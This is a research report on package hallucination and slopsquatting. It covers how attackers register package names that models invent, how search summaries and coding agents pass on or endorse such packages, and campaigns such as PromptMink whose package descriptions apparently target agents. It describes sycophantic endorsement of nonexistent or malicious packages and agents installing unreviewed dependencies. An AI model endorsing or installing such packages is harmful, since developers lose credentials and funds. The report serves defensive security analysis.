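# Do AI systems that check or recommend code dependencies amplify the errors of other AI systems?

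## Hallucinated packages, and what it would mean for a second AI to amplify them

Package hallucination occurs when a language model writing code names a software package that does not exist. This is a security risk because almost anyone can register an unused name on the large public package indexes, including one that a model made up. If an attacker registers that name, a developer who follows the model's advice installs the attacker's package. Often another system processes the advice before the developer sees it, such as a search engine's AI summary, a coding agent, an automated code reviewer or a dependency scanner. That system can stop the error, but it can also pass it on with a recommendation attached, which may leave the developer worse off than with the first model alone.

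### Packages, names and slopsquatting

A package is reusable software, and the packages a program relies on are its dependencies. Developers install packages from a registry, a public index in which each package has its own name. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports about 857,000 names on PyPI and 4.2 million on npm in July 2026. Anyone with an email address can upload a package to either registry, and neither reviews a first upload.

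To install a package, a developer types `pip install` or `npm install` followed by the package's name. The installer looks up that name in the registry, downloads what it finds, and does the same for the package's dependencies. It doesn't check whether the package is the one the developer intended.

Language models that work from memory predict likely text from patterns in their training data rather than looking packages up. Nesbitt (2025), in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, explains that the predicted name sometimes belongs to a real package and sometimes does not. A hallucinated package is one that a model presents as real although it did not exist at the time.

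An attacker can exploit a hallucinated package name by publishing a package under it. Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant for a script that extracts tables from PDF bank statements. The assistant writes the script and tells her to run `pip install statement-tables` first. If no package of that name exists, the command fails and she loses a minute. But an attacker may have asked the same assistant similar questions last month, noted the name, and uploaded a package under it that copies passwords. The command then installs that package, with no error to warn her.

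Slopsquatting means registering a package name that a model has hallucinated, so that people or agents who follow the model install the attacker's package. Seth Larson suggested the term in April 2025 in a conversation with Nesbitt. Typosquatting, an older attack, uses a name close to a real package's name and relies on a human slip, such as a dropped letter. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, compared 76,489 hallucinated Python names with the nearest real ones. Only 13.4% were within one or two character changes of a real name, and 48.6% needed six or more. A filter that looks for near-copies of known packages would have missed most of them.

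The obvious defence is an existence check, which looks up the package name in the registry. In the invented example, this works until the attacker uploads a package under that name. After that, the lookup finds the package, but Spracklen and colleagues point out that a package's presence in a registry does not confirm its credibility.

Packages on npm can carry scripts that run during installation, and until recently npm ran them automatically. Since version 12, released in July 2026, npm runs a dependency's scripts only if the developer has explicitly allowed them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The package's ordinary code still runs as soon as a program loads it. In August, The Hacker News (2026) reported on a campaign of nearly 800 malicious npm packages that needed no install scripts, because developers following the accompanying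 instructions would load the package in their own code. The researcher who described the campaign said only that the names "appear" to be slopsquatted or random, so a link to hallucination remains unproven.

### How often models invent packages

Spracklen and colleagues presented the first large measurement of hallucinated packages at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. They tested 16 models from 2023 and early 2024, which were already old by the time of the conference. Three were commercial GPT models and 13 were open models, which anyone can download and run. Half of the prompts were popular questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. For the other half, the researchers had a Llama 2 model turn the descriptions of frequently downloaded packages into coding tasks. All 16 models wrote Python and 14 also wrote JavaScript, which made 30 tests of 19,200 samples each, or 576,000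 samples in total.

Extracting package names from the samples was difficult because code loads modules, the units inside a package, and a module's name need not match the package's. For example, the Python module `yaml` comes from the package PyYAML. Install commands are unambiguous, but they appeared in only 7% of the output. So the researchers also asked each model to list the packages needed to run the code it had just written and, separately, the packages that would help with the original task. They then compared every name with a copy of the registries' contents from January 2024.

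The models mentioned packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of those mentions were hallucinations. The hallucination rate averaged 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. Spracklen and colleagues treat these rates as lower bounds because any hallucinated name that someone had registered before January 2024 would have counted as real.

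The study's hallucination rates are now out of date. Its other main finding, about repetition, bears more directly on what a second system can do. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced a hallucinated package and ran each one ten more times, on four models and in Python only. In 43% of cases the same invented name came back in all ten runs, and in 39% it never came back. Restricting the models to their more probable words slightly raised the hallucination rate. Much of the error is therefore stable, so an attacker can collect names today that the same model will give to other people next month. It also means that asking the same model the same question again is a poor way to check its answer.

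Aleksandr Churilov, an independent researcher, reran the prompts in April 2026 on five newer models, with one answer per prompt and 199,840 answers in all. The figures here come from the fourth version of his paper, dated November 2026, which replaces the numbers in the first three versions, where some correct import statements had been counted as invented packages. For the fourth version, he checked the candidate names against the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least twelve hours apart. He counted a name as hallucinated only if the package did not exist when the model wrote it.

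| Model | Hallucinated share of package mentions | Share of answers with at least one hallucinated package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest share of faulty package mentions but the lowest share of faulty answers because it gave no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts. An answer without code contains no packages, so it lowers the share of faulty answers without affecting the share of faulty mentions.

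On these numbers, the best model of 2026 hallucinates packages about as often as the best of 2024. But the open model, DeepSeek V3.2, now performs about as well as the commercial ones, whereas its 2024 predecessors were several times worse. One open model is weak evidence of a general trend, though, and Churilov warns that smaller or older open models still in use may hallucinate at the old rates.

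The comparison across the two years is also rough, even though the prompts match. Most of the names in the earlier study came from asking a model to list packages, whereas Churilov took his from install commands and import statements in the code itself. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower their rates. Missed forms of the install command also lower the measured rates. Still, a rate of about 4% seems a fair working figure for a model of this class that answers from memory. A coding agent that can search a registry might do much better, but Churilov did not test any.

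### What a second system can do with the error

Both studies measured a generator, the AI system that first names the package or writes the code. A checker is any AI system that later summarises, validates, recommends or reviews what the generator produced. A reviewer is a checker that reads code changes before a project accepts them.

A checker can catch the invented package `statement-tables` by telling the developer that it doesn't exist or by removing the line that names it. It can also let the name through, as when a reviewer comments on the error handling but leaves the install command alone.

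A checker can also make the same error. If the developer asks a second assistant how to read tables from bank statements, and it also suggests `statement-tables`, she has two apparently independent sources for a package that does not exist. Such overlap does occur, as all five of Churilov's models invented 104 of the same names.

The checker can also endorse the name, meaning it states that the package or code is sound, which may raise a person's trust in it. The endorsement can include details that nobody supplied. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) records a model that attributed a nonexistent npm package to Microsoft. Such an attribution removes the reader's reason to look the package up.

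In practice, there is no sharp line between letting a package through and endorsing it. If a reviewer approves a code change without mentioning its packages, the approval contains no claim about them, but the developer may well assume it covers them.

### When a checker makes things worse

Amplification means that adding a checker leads to more harmful installs than having no checker. This can happen even when the checker catches some errors, if people behave differently with it than without it. A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows when it happens.

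A generator mentions 1,000 packages, of which 40 are fake. Without a checker, people install a fake package with probability *u* (for unchecked). With a checker, they drop the names it catches and install the ones it has endorsed with probability *e*. The checker's miss rate *m* is the share of the generator's errors that it lets through; for simplicity, every name that gets through counts as endorsed. The expected numbers of bad installs are then:

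- without the checker: 40 × *u*
- with the checker: 40 × *m* × *e*

The second number is larger than the first when *m* is greater than *u*/*e*. Suppose that people install 30% of unchecked names and 60% of endorsed ones, so the threshold is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. Without a checker, people install 12 of the 40 fakes. A checker that misses a quarter of the fakes lets 10 through, and people install 6 of them. A checker that misses 80% lets 32 through, and people install 19.2 on average, about seven more than with no checker. A test that counted only catches would still make this second checker look useful, because it catches eight fakes.

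Installing a hallucinated package does harm only if an attacker has registered its name, which is uncommon. In Churilov's data, about 1% of the hallucinated names were registered within six months, not necessarily by attackers. Accounting for this reduces both numbers by the same proportion and doesn't change the threshold, provided that attackers are no more likely to register names that checkers miss than other names. They might be more likely to, because a name that several models accept reaches more victims.

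The values of *u* and *e* are made up because neither study observed what developers do with a suggested name. Spracklen and colleagues assumed in their model of the attack that users fully trust the names they get. That is reasonable for estimating the worst case, but it sets *u* to 1, so an endorsement can't increase trust any further. Trust can amplify errors only if developers are somewhat careful to begin with and become less careful once a second system has approved the code.

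A checker that adds neither trust nor errors of its own therefore cannot amplify anything. If *e* equals *u*, the threshold is 1, and *m* cannot exceed 1, so even a checker that misses every error changes nothing. If the checker adds *a* fake packages that the generator never mentioned, it does net harm when (40*m* + *a*) × *e* exceeds 40 × *u*. With *e* equal to *u*, a checker that misses a quarter of the fakes would have to add more than 30 new ones to do net harm, while one that misses 80% would need to add only nine.

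The miss rate in this calculation is the checker's rate on the errors that the generator actually makes. A checker's score on fake packages in general can be a poor guide to that rate. Suppose, again for illustration, that a checker catches 90% of fake names made up by a tester, but would itself have produced 25 of the generator's 40 fakes and accepts all of those. If it also misses a tenth of the other 15, an average of 26.5 fakes get through. Its miss rate on the generator's errors is then 66%, compared with 10% on the tester's, and this crosses the threshold for the values of *u* and *e* used above.

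Two models have correlated errors when they make the same errors more often than they would by chance. Shared training data is one possible cause. This correlation raises *m* even when nobody pressures the checker.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user says or implies, even when it is false. A developer who asks "how do I configure `statement-tables`?" has implied that the package exists, and a sycophantic checker may accept that. Sycophancy can change both sides of the condition at once, because an answer that fails to reject the name may also praise it, which raises *e*. A related bias is self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output, or that of similar models, too highly. It would matter most where the same model writes and reviews the code.

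These causes can look identical from outside, since a fake name gets through in each case, but they call for different remedies. Varying the question is one way to separate sycophancy from the rest. If a checker rejects `statement-tables` when someone asks neutrally whether it exists, but accepts it when the user assumes it does, the checker is deferring to the user. If it accepts the name either way, training it to be less agreeable will not help, and it needs information from outside the model.

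## An AI search summary of a malicious package

On 8 January 2025, the security company Socket described four npm packages that stole cryptocurrency keys. Google's search results included a positive AI-written summary of one of them. *Gmail For Exfiltration* (Boychenko, 2025) reproduces a screenshot of the summary and warns that such texts "may inadvertently lend credibility and legitimacy to malicious software". In this report's terms, the summary was a checker's endorsement of an attacker's package.

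The package, `@async-mutex/mutex`, imitated `async-mutex`, a popular package that stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. The imitation intercepted private keys for Solana, a blockchain, and sent them to the attacker through Gmail, which security tools tend to treat as ordinary traffic. Anyone who has a wallet's private key can move the money in that wallet.

The name looks official because npm lets an account publish under a prefix that matches the account's own name, and the attacker had an account called `async-mutex`. The name is also seven characters longer than the original, so a filter for one- or two-character typos would miss it. An existence check would pass it too, since the package was on the registry. But the imitation could be recognized by its download count, which was 240, compared with more than 93 million for the real package. Boychenko reported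 weekly downloads of about one million for the real package and zero for the imitation.

### How a publisher's description becomes a recommendation

Boychenko doesn't explain how Google produced the summary. Search summaries generally work by retrieving pages that match a query and having a language model condense them, so the likely sequence is this:

1. The attacker uploads the package with a README, a file that introduces the package to its users. npm displays the README on the package's page.
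2. The search engine indexes that page, along with any other pages the attacker has written about the package.
3. A developer searches for the package's name, and the search engine retrieves those pages because they match it best.
4. A language model condenses them into a few sentences about what the package does.
5. The developer reads those sentences in the search results, often before opening any of the pages.

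The code that steals the keys is in the package's files, which nothing in this sequence examines. The model's only source is the publisher's description of the package, so even an accurate summary can mislead the developer about what the package does.

The problem is worst for packages that hardly anyone uses. A popular package has tutorials, bug reports and forum questions by many people, whereas the publisher may have written every page about a new one. Even an apparent second source may come from the same person. Boychenko found that the publisher of two of the other malicious packages had also set up two GitHub repositories, which offered tools for Solana developers and imported the malicious packages. A summary that drew on both the registry page and such a repository would still be based only on what the attacker wrote.

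In an interview transcribed in *Software Engineering Daily Podcast* (Gooding, 2025), Feross Aboukhadijeh, Socket's founder and chief executive, argued that many attacks are obvious to anyone who looks at the source code, but that very few people look because everyone assumes somebody else has vetted it. An AI summary under a search engine's name could strengthen that assumption.

Socket itself launched AI summaries of the most popular npm packages in November 2023. Gerard (2023), in *Introducing Socket AI Package Summaries*, presented them as a quick way to understand a package's features and syntax. A description of features doesn't show whether a package is safe, although a reader in a hurry may think it does.

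It is less clear that the summary leaves the developer worse off. If she opened the npm page instead, she would find the same friendly README. The summary meets the amplification condition only if it makes her more likely to install the package than the README would. It might do so for two reasons. First, she knows that a publisher wrote the README, but the summary comes from Google and restates the publisher's claims as facts. Second, the npm page shows the weekly downloads, and a summary that omits them leaves her without the clearest warning.

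### Whether agreeableness plays a part

Sycophancy is a poor explanation for the Google summary. A search for a package's name expresses almost no opinion, so the model has little to agree with. Even a model with no tendency to please its users would describe the package favourably if it accepted the claims in the retrieved README without checking them.

Training for agreeableness could still contribute in smaller ways, and may explain the friendly tone. But a curt summary of the same README would still present the package as a tool for managing shared data and mislead the developer just as much about the code. The wording of the query could matter more if the developer asked for the best way to use `@async-mutex/mutex` in a wallet program, because that question assumes the package is suitable.

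A full test would vary both the question and the retrieved pages. Varying the question would show how much the model's answer depends on the user's framing. Researchers could then keep the query fixed and add a page that identifies the package as malware. If the added page turned the recommendation into a warning, while rewording the query made little difference, that would show that the answer depends mainly on the sources.

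Boychenko's post is now such a page. A search for the package today would probably retrieve it, and the summary might well include a warning. That warning would not have helped a developer who searched before Socket published its findings, when the package was live and the only descriptions of it came from the attacker. A summary that relies on other people's warnings is least useful in this early period, when an attack is most likely to succeed.

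The search engine could likely remedy this by attributing the description to the publisher and showing the package's age and download count in the summary, or by consulting a scanner that examines package code.

### How much the screenshot can support

Boychenko made the observation as a "side and cautionary note" in a post about key theft, and the evidence is a single screenshot. The post doesn't include the exact query or indicate whether repeated searches gave the same result, and AI summaries can vary between searches. The screenshot is also nearly two years old, so it is weak evidence about current systems. It shows that a search summary could describe malware favourably, but estimating a miss rate would require the results for many malicious packages, including any for which Google displayed a warning or no summary.

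The post doesn't link any installation to the summary either. The 240 downloads are an upper limit on installations from npm up to that point, and npm's counts include automated downloads by mirrors and security scanners. The package had no weekly downloads at the time of the report, so it was hardly spreading. Even if the summary made people more trusting, it probably caused little harm here.

The package was a typosquat, and nothing in Boychenko's account suggests that a language model invented its name. But a search summary can go wrong in the same way for a hallucinated name, because once an attacker registers it, that package also has a real page and a README for the search engine to retrieve. The two cases differ in how the developer comes to search for the package.

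Suppose a coding assistant recommends that a developer install `statement-tables`, a package name it made up, and an attacker has already registered that name. The developer searches for the package before installing it and gets an AI summary of the attacker's README, which describes a tool for extracting tables from bank statements. The summary seems to confirm the recommendation independently, but it only repeats the attacker's description.

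The January incident illustrates only the second half of that sequence. Aboukhadijeh described the first half in the interview, saying that attackers had already started registering hallucinated names. He considered this especially dangerous when an agent runs the resulting code without human involvement. Neither his account nor Boychenko's screenshot documents a case in which a hallucinated name later received an AI endorsement.

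Socket also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells dependency scanning. Boychenko's post recommends the company's GitHub app, command-line tool and browser extension. *The Rise of Slopsquatting* (Gooding, 2025), a longer Socket post from that April, ends with a similar recommendation. This interest is a reason to be more cautious about the wider risk from AI summaries, for which Boychenko's post offers only this example. It doesn't cast doubt on the finding that the package stole keys, since Boychenko published excerpts of code from the campaign.

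Gooding's post on slopsquatting also describes a case in which search summaries may matter less. In "vibe coding", a developer describes a program and lets a model write it. She may never type or search for a package name, and so never see a search summary. The coding agent reads the package's description for her and can act on it directly.

### PromptMink: descriptions that may have been written for agents

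A malware campaign that began in September 2025 suggests that attackers have noticed this. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes the campaign for ReversingLabs, which, like Socket, sells software scanning. The company named the campaign PromptMink and attributed it to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. Over seven months, its researchers found 60 packages, with more than 300 versions in total.

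Some of the packages were bait. They offered functions for cryptocurrency programs and contained no malicious code, but they listed other packages as dependencies, a few of which stole passwords and keys. A developer who installed the bait also installed the malware.

The READMEs contained boasts about how well the packages did their jobs. From these boasts and the large number of packages, Pezo inferred that the real targets "might have been" coding agents looking for a package to fit a task. He also pointed out that attackers have an advantage over agents because they can test a description on a model before publishing it, which they can't do with the particular developer they hope to deceive.

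Pezo reported two uses of a bait package called `@solana-launchpad/sdk`. In January 2026, a bot named Zora wrote on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post about their work, that the package had a function the bot needed to create a cryptocurrency. On 28 February, a code change added the package as a dependency of `openpaw-graveyard`, an autonomous crypto-trading program apparently built for a programming contest. The project's history lists Anthropic's model Claude Opus as a co-author of that change.

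The title of Pezo's report goes further than this evidence. A co-author label shows that Claude helped with the change, but not who chose the package. A person could have found it and told Claude to add it. The Moltbook post is closer to a model explaining its own choice, but a bot's stated reasons are weak evidence of what led to the choice, and its owner may have directed it. Pezo also claimed that the group's packages had deceived coding agents more successfully than people. Two examples, with no comparable count of human victims, can't establish that.

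The February change also does not prove that the README persuaded the model. The bait package's own code was harmless, so an agent would have had to inspect the dependencies to find anything wrong. A model might also have chosen the package because its functions matched the task, regardless of the README's boasts.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that misleading descriptions can make agents select tools unreliably and that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. The warning concerns the tools an agent calls while it works, and the guidance gives no measurements for software packages. Choosing a package is similar, however, because the agent also compares descriptions that other people have supplied.

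PromptMink also differs from the Google case in who makes the decision. A search summary can cause harm only by influencing a person, who may still notice the download count or read the code. An agent with permission to install packages can read a package's description and install it immediately. Gooding's *How AI Agents Expand the Software Supply Chain Attack Surface* summarises a 2026 talk in which Aboukhadijeh described agents that select dependencies and run code with a developer's credentials, often with no human review.

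Pezo found leftover chatbot responses in the package files, including an offer to disguise the README, and concluded that the attackers had used language models to create the packages. If so, one model helped prepare material that another model accepted. But the attackers intended the deception, so the second model was not repeating an error made by the first.

In Pezo's last example, which bears on the role of agreeableness, he connected Google's Gemini model to ReversingLabs' database of package scans and asked it about `@solana-launchpad/sdk`. Gemini advised against using the package. This is one demonstration by a company of its own product, and Pezo gives no result for Gemini without the database. Still, it fits the view that these failures depend heavily on what information the model has, since the database supplied a warning missing from the package's own description.

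## Invented package names copied into documentation and agent instructions

Attackers wrote the misleading text in the Google and PromptMink cases, but an invented package name can also spread through documentation whose writers meant no harm. Once the name is in a README or an instruction file, later readers can find it even if no model invents it again. Security researchers have traced two such names, `huggingface-cli` and `react-codeshift`, from their apparent invention to downloads. The downloads did no harm because the researchers had registered both names.

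### huggingface-cli

Hugging Face runs a popular website for sharing AI models and has a command-line tool for downloading them. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, Dania Durnas gives the correct command to install the tool as `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`. Around the start of 2024, language models were suggesting `pip install huggingface-cli` instead, although PyPI had no package of that name.

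Bar Lanyado came across the invented name `huggingface-cli` in a test he describes in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (2024). In 2023 he had put 457 programming questions to GPT-3.5 and received at least one invented package for almost 30% of them. For the later, larger test he put 47,803 "how to" questions about five programming languages to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro and Cohere's Coral. His prompt told the models to admit when they didn't know an answer, but they still hallucinated packages at rates from 22.2% for GPT-3.5 to 64.5% for Gemini.

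To see whether the models repeated themselves, Lanyado picked 20 questions that had produced an invented package and asked each model every question 100 times. He reports a "repetitiveness" of 13.6% to 24.2%, depending on the model, but doesn't define the measure. He gives no separate figure for `huggingface-cli`, though Simon Willison's note, also titled *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, lists it among the names that recurred.

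In January 2024 Lanyado uploaded an empty package called `huggingface-cli` to PyPI. To estimate how many downloads came from mirrors and scanners, he also uploaded a dummy package called `blabladsa123`, which nobody had any reason to install. Over three months, `huggingface-cli` had more than 30,000 downloads that he considered authentic.

The better-supported figure is 30,000, which appears in Lanyado's own post and which Willison quoted four days later, on 1 April 2024. Some reports give 15,000, which may be an earlier count, since Lanyado noted that the total was still rising.

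"Authentic" here means only that automatic scanning doesn't explain the downloads. Some may not have resulted from a model's advice. The real tool's command was called `huggingface-cli`, so a person could easily have guessed that the package had the same name. Automated builds may also reinstall their dependencies each time they run, so one project could account for many downloads. The dummy package's downloads can't rule out either explanation, because nobody would guess its name and no project depended on it.

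Lanyado then searched GitHub and found that several large companies used or recommended the package. His example is the README of an Alibaba research project, which included instructions to install it. Durnas writes that Alibaba had copied and pasted the hallucinated command, but Lanyado reports only that the instruction was there. Whoever wrote the README may have taken the command from a chatbot, found it in other documentation or guessed it. People also get such names wrong without a chatbot. Willison, while correcting the models, gives the package as `huggingface[cli]` instead of `huggingface_hub[cli]`.

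Wherever the command came from, the README gave it a large company's backing. A developer who doubted a chatbot's suggestion and searched for the name could have found what looked like independent confirmation. Until Lanyado uploaded a package under that name in January 2024, the command would at least have failed when she ran it, which would have warned her.

### react-codeshift

The second invented name, `react-codeshift`, has a clearer origin. It blends `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. A codemod is a script that rewrites existing code automatically, for example to suit a new version of a library. Facebook's `jscodeshift` runs codemods of any kind, while the React team's `react-codemod` contains codemods for React, a widely used library for building web pages.

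*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (2026), by Charlie Eriksen of the security software company Aikido, describes finding it. Eriksen had been searching npm packages, and later GitHub, for `npx` commands that named packages nobody had registered. The `npx` program downloads an npm package if necessary and runs it.

He traced `react-codeshift` to a single commit, or saved set of changes, made on 17 October 2025 in the GitHub repository `wshobson/agents`. The commit added 47 agent skills, which are files of instructions that coding agents load for particular tasks. At least two of the skills told the agent to run `npx react-codeshift` and gave plausible file paths for the codemods inside the package.

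Eriksen describes the skills as written by a language model, with no apparent human review, and treats the name as a hallucination. Durnas, his colleague at Aikido, is more careful and writes that "we can guess" a model invented the name while generating the files. This is a good guess, given the blended name and the bulk upload. Neither reports asking a model for a similar file to see whether it would produce the same name.

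When Eriksen registered `react-codeshift` on 14 January 2026, the name was in 237 repositories. He traces all of them to the October commit and describes several kinds of copy:

| Where the name appeared | Who or what put it there | Change to the text |
|---|---|---|
| At least two skills in the original repository | Probably a language model; the repository's owner or a contributor published the files | New text |
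| About 100 forks with the same file path | GitHub's copying function, at a user's request | None |
| More than 30 repositories belonging to one user | That user | None mentioned |
| A handful of repositories with different folders | Unknown | Files moved |
| A Japanese translation | Unknown; a person or a model | Translated, with the name kept |
| A version for another package runner | Unknown | `npx` changed to `bunx`, with the name kept |

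Eriksen says that nearly all of the 237 repositories are direct forks, though the groups he lists account for well under 237. A fork copies a whole repository, and a GitHub user can make one with a few clicks, so the user may never have opened the skill that names the package. The repositories therefore probably go back to one model's output in one batch of files, rather than to 237 separate AI endorsements.

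The translation and the `bunx` version are more interesting because a person or program changed the text and could have looked up the package while doing so. But translators normally leave commands as they are, and a search-and-replace could have turned `npx` into `bunx` without anyone reading the rest of the line.

After Eriksen registered the name, the package was downloaded about 74 times on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 times on the next five. He writes that previously unclaimed names like this one usually get 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, as mirrors and scanners fetch the new package, and none after that. He concluded that the 12 later downloads came from agents following the skills.

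The comparison makes it likely that something other than routine scanning caused those downloads, but it doesn't show that an agent made any of them. A developer could have read the skill and typed the command, or a slower scanner could have downloaded the package. Durnas reports that the malicious npm package `unused-imports`, whose name resembles the real `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, still had 233 downloads a week in early February, and those downloads are just as hard to interpret. She suggests that developers might be following AI recommendations, reinstalling an existing dependency or using old documentation.

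The two cases also show that the number of copies is a poor guide to the number of installs. `react-codeshift` was in 237 repositories and had 12 unexplained downloads in five days, whereas `huggingface-cli` averaged more than 300 downloads a day. Eriksen notes that none of the repositories was major. Many of the forks may belong to people who never used the React skills.

Someone seems to have corrected the original since. A 7 March audit by the security company Snyk, published on skills.sh's *react-modernization* (2026) page, describes a skill that runs `npx jscodeshift` and `npx codemod`. But forks of the original repository don't get a correction until their owners bring in the update.

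### How a written instruction changes what an agent does

When a task matches a skill, the agent's software adds the skill's text to the model's input. The model can then read the install command there and doesn't need to recall a package name. Some skill formats also have separate fields for packages. An example in *ai vs package management*, from the Swedish technical university KTH, lists an npm package to install and two other dependencies with their versions.

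A skill in effect gives everyone who loads it the same answer from a model. Suppose a model gives an invented name in 5% of its answers to a certain question. If 1,000 developers each ask the question, about 50 of them receive the invented name. If one developer instead saves a single answer as a skill that 1,000 others load, the average is still 50, but there is a 95% chance that none of them receives the invented name and a 5% chance that all of them do.

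Writing the answer down therefore doesn't increase the expected number of bad suggestions. It could reduce that number if the author runs each command before publishing the file and removes the ones that fail. Apparently nobody ran this test on the 47 skills. It would have exposed `react-codeshift` because npm had nothing to download.

The harm can increase in other ways. An attacker can find invented names by searching GitHub, which is easier than questioning a model thousands of times, and can see roughly how widely each one has spread. The file also stays in use after the model that wrote it has improved. And people may trust a skill more than a chatbot's reply because it looks like maintained documentation, so the same 50 bad suggestions could lead to more installs.

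The later agent could still prevent the install by looking the package up. Eriksen claims that agents run whatever commands a skill contains and that, like most people, they agree when `npx` asks for permission to install a package, but he presents no test of this. Until 14 January, an agent would have received an error and might then have found `jscodeshift`. After that date, the name would have passed a check that the package existed.

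It is hard to tell from this case whether training for agreeableness matters. An agent that runs a command from a skill is following instructions its user chose to install, which is usually what the user wants. The instruction implies that the package exists, and models sometimes accept a false name supplied in a prompt. But even an agent willing to contradict its user could run the command because nothing led it to doubt the name.

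### Unclaimed names in llms.txt files

Companies also publish instructions for agents on their own websites. An llms.txt file is a plain-text guide to a site that an agent can read more easily than web pages, and llms-full.txt is a longer version. According to the revised text of *llms txt* (2024), the proposal that introduced the format, thousands of sites have such a file. Some documentation platforms generate the file automatically, and can copy a wrong package name into it from the documentation written for people.

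In August 2026, Israeli security researchers reported that some of these files referred to unregistered package or domain names. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, they examined 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found 8,265 llms.txt and llms-full.txt files. Of these, 120 (about 1.5%), each on a different site, contained at least one such name. The Bosnian news site Mondo's *Popularni AI agenti uhvaćeni u opasnom propustu* adds that the files contained 227 commands referring to such names.

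These counts include web domains as well as packages, and TechRadar lists human error, renamed or abandoned packages and copying mistakes as possible causes alongside hallucinated documentation, so the counts don't measure hallucination. An attacker can register the name whatever the cause. But the cause matters when asking whether AI systems amplify each other's errors, because an agent that follows a typing mistake in a company's documentation is repeating a person's error.

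The researchers also tested whether anyone would act on the instructions. They registered several of the unclaimed package names and uploaded harmless code that contacted their server when it ran. Mondo reports that within an hour they received a signal from a computer system at a Fortune 500 company. Several dozen more followed from other large companies and startups. The researchers analysed the processes on those systems and found that Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes were among the agents that had started the installations.

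This is much better evidence of agent activity than Eriksen's download counts, because it identifies the program behind an installation and shows that the code ran. It doesn't show where each agent got the name, which could have come from the llms.txt file, the company's ordinary documentation or an instruction from its user. The news reports also don't give the number of signals for each agent, or how often agents read one of these files and declined to install the package, so they can't be used to calculate a miss rate.

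Mondo reports that somebody else registered at least one of the names and used it to distribute real malware. The llms.txt file of Clerk, a company that provides login software for websites, had contained the command `npx clerk-next-fix-auth-protection` when no package of that name existed. Clerk later fixed the file, and it isn't known whether the package infected anyone.

OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, gives a more modest picture of the malware. The entry, dated 24 July 2026, lists two versions of the package. Its analysis of the later version found no working functions, only installation scripts that sent the user's name, the computer's name, the current folder and the time to an outside server. The analysis calls this a "reconnaissance probe". An attacker could use such a probe to find promising targets, but a security researcher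 testing for the same weakness might write a very similar one, and the entry doesn't identify who registered the name. The package also relied on installation scripts, which npm now blocks by default.

Most llms.txt files probably have little influence on agents. Ahrefs' *97% of llms.txt Files Never Get Read (137,000 Sites Analyzed)* bases the figure in its title on server logs and live traffic. But low average readership is compatible with the signals the researchers received. Coding agents have more reason to open a software company's documentation than a typical company's website, and a single file could produce those signals if many agents use it.

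### Whether copied names enter training data

Future models may also learn these names from public text. An agent using such a model could then repeat the error even if it had loaded no skill and read no website. For that to happen, a crawler must collect the text, the model's developer must keep it when filtering the data, and the model must learn the name well enough to produce it in an answer.

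There is some evidence for the first step. Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose archive of web pages many AI developers use for training data, requested an llms.txt file from about 5.2 million sites in its July 2026 crawl. Most of the sites had none, but the crawl can now collect the files that do exist. This doesn't show whether the archive holds any of the 120 files with unclaimed package names. Public GitHub repositories are another common source of training data, so it is plausible that an AI developer has collected some copies of the name `react-codeshift`.

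The next two steps are conjecture for these names. Model developers commonly remove duplicate documents before training, so 100 identical forks might have little more effect than one. The data may also include articles such as Eriksen's, which identify `react-codeshift` as an invented name and give the correct commands. Training on those articles could make a model less likely to suggest the name.

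If the name appeared in a later model's answers, that would not prove the model had learned it from the skills. Spracklen and colleagues found that models often repeat the names they invent. Several models also invent some of the same names independently, and `react-codeshift` is such a natural blend that a model could easily produce it without having seen the skills.

A better test would ask models for help with React codemods and compare those whose training data ended before 17 October 2025 with later ones. If the later models suggested `react-codeshift` more often, but suggested similar invented names that nobody had copied no more often, the copies would be a likely cause. Researchers would have to count the name by hand, because it has belonged to a real package since January 2026 and a check like Churilov's would mark it as correct.

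## Models asked whether a package exists, and models handed a name that does not

A skill that tells an agent to run `npx react-codeshift` is written as if the package exists. Without access to the registry, the model can object only if it has some idea of which packages are real and raises the problem unprompted. Spracklen and colleagues tested that knowledge on its own by asking models directly whether packages existed, and most models did fairly well. *Refusing the Impossible*, from September 2026, covers 17 models that users asked for help with nonexistent packages as if they were real. Even the largest models usually went along with requests for invented npm and Rust packages.

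### Asking the question directly

Spracklen and colleagues drew random samples of real and invented package names from the models' output and asked about each one: "Is [package name] a valid Python package?" GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek Coder 6.7B each judged names they had produced and, separately, names from other models. Judging other models' names is closer to a checker's job.

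All the models except CodeLlama were right more than 75% of the time about names they had generated themselves. The paper also reports each model's precision (the share of its verdicts of a given kind that were right) and recall (the share of names of that kind that it found). GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.89 on both measures for its own names and 0.91 on both for other models' names. GPT-3.5 scored 0.82 and 0.78 respectively, and DeepSeek scored about 0.8 in both tests. These three models were therefore about as good at judging other models' names as their own. Spracklen and colleagues concluded that the models implicitly understand their own patterns of error. A simpler explanation is that invented names look unfamiliar to a model, whichever model invented them.

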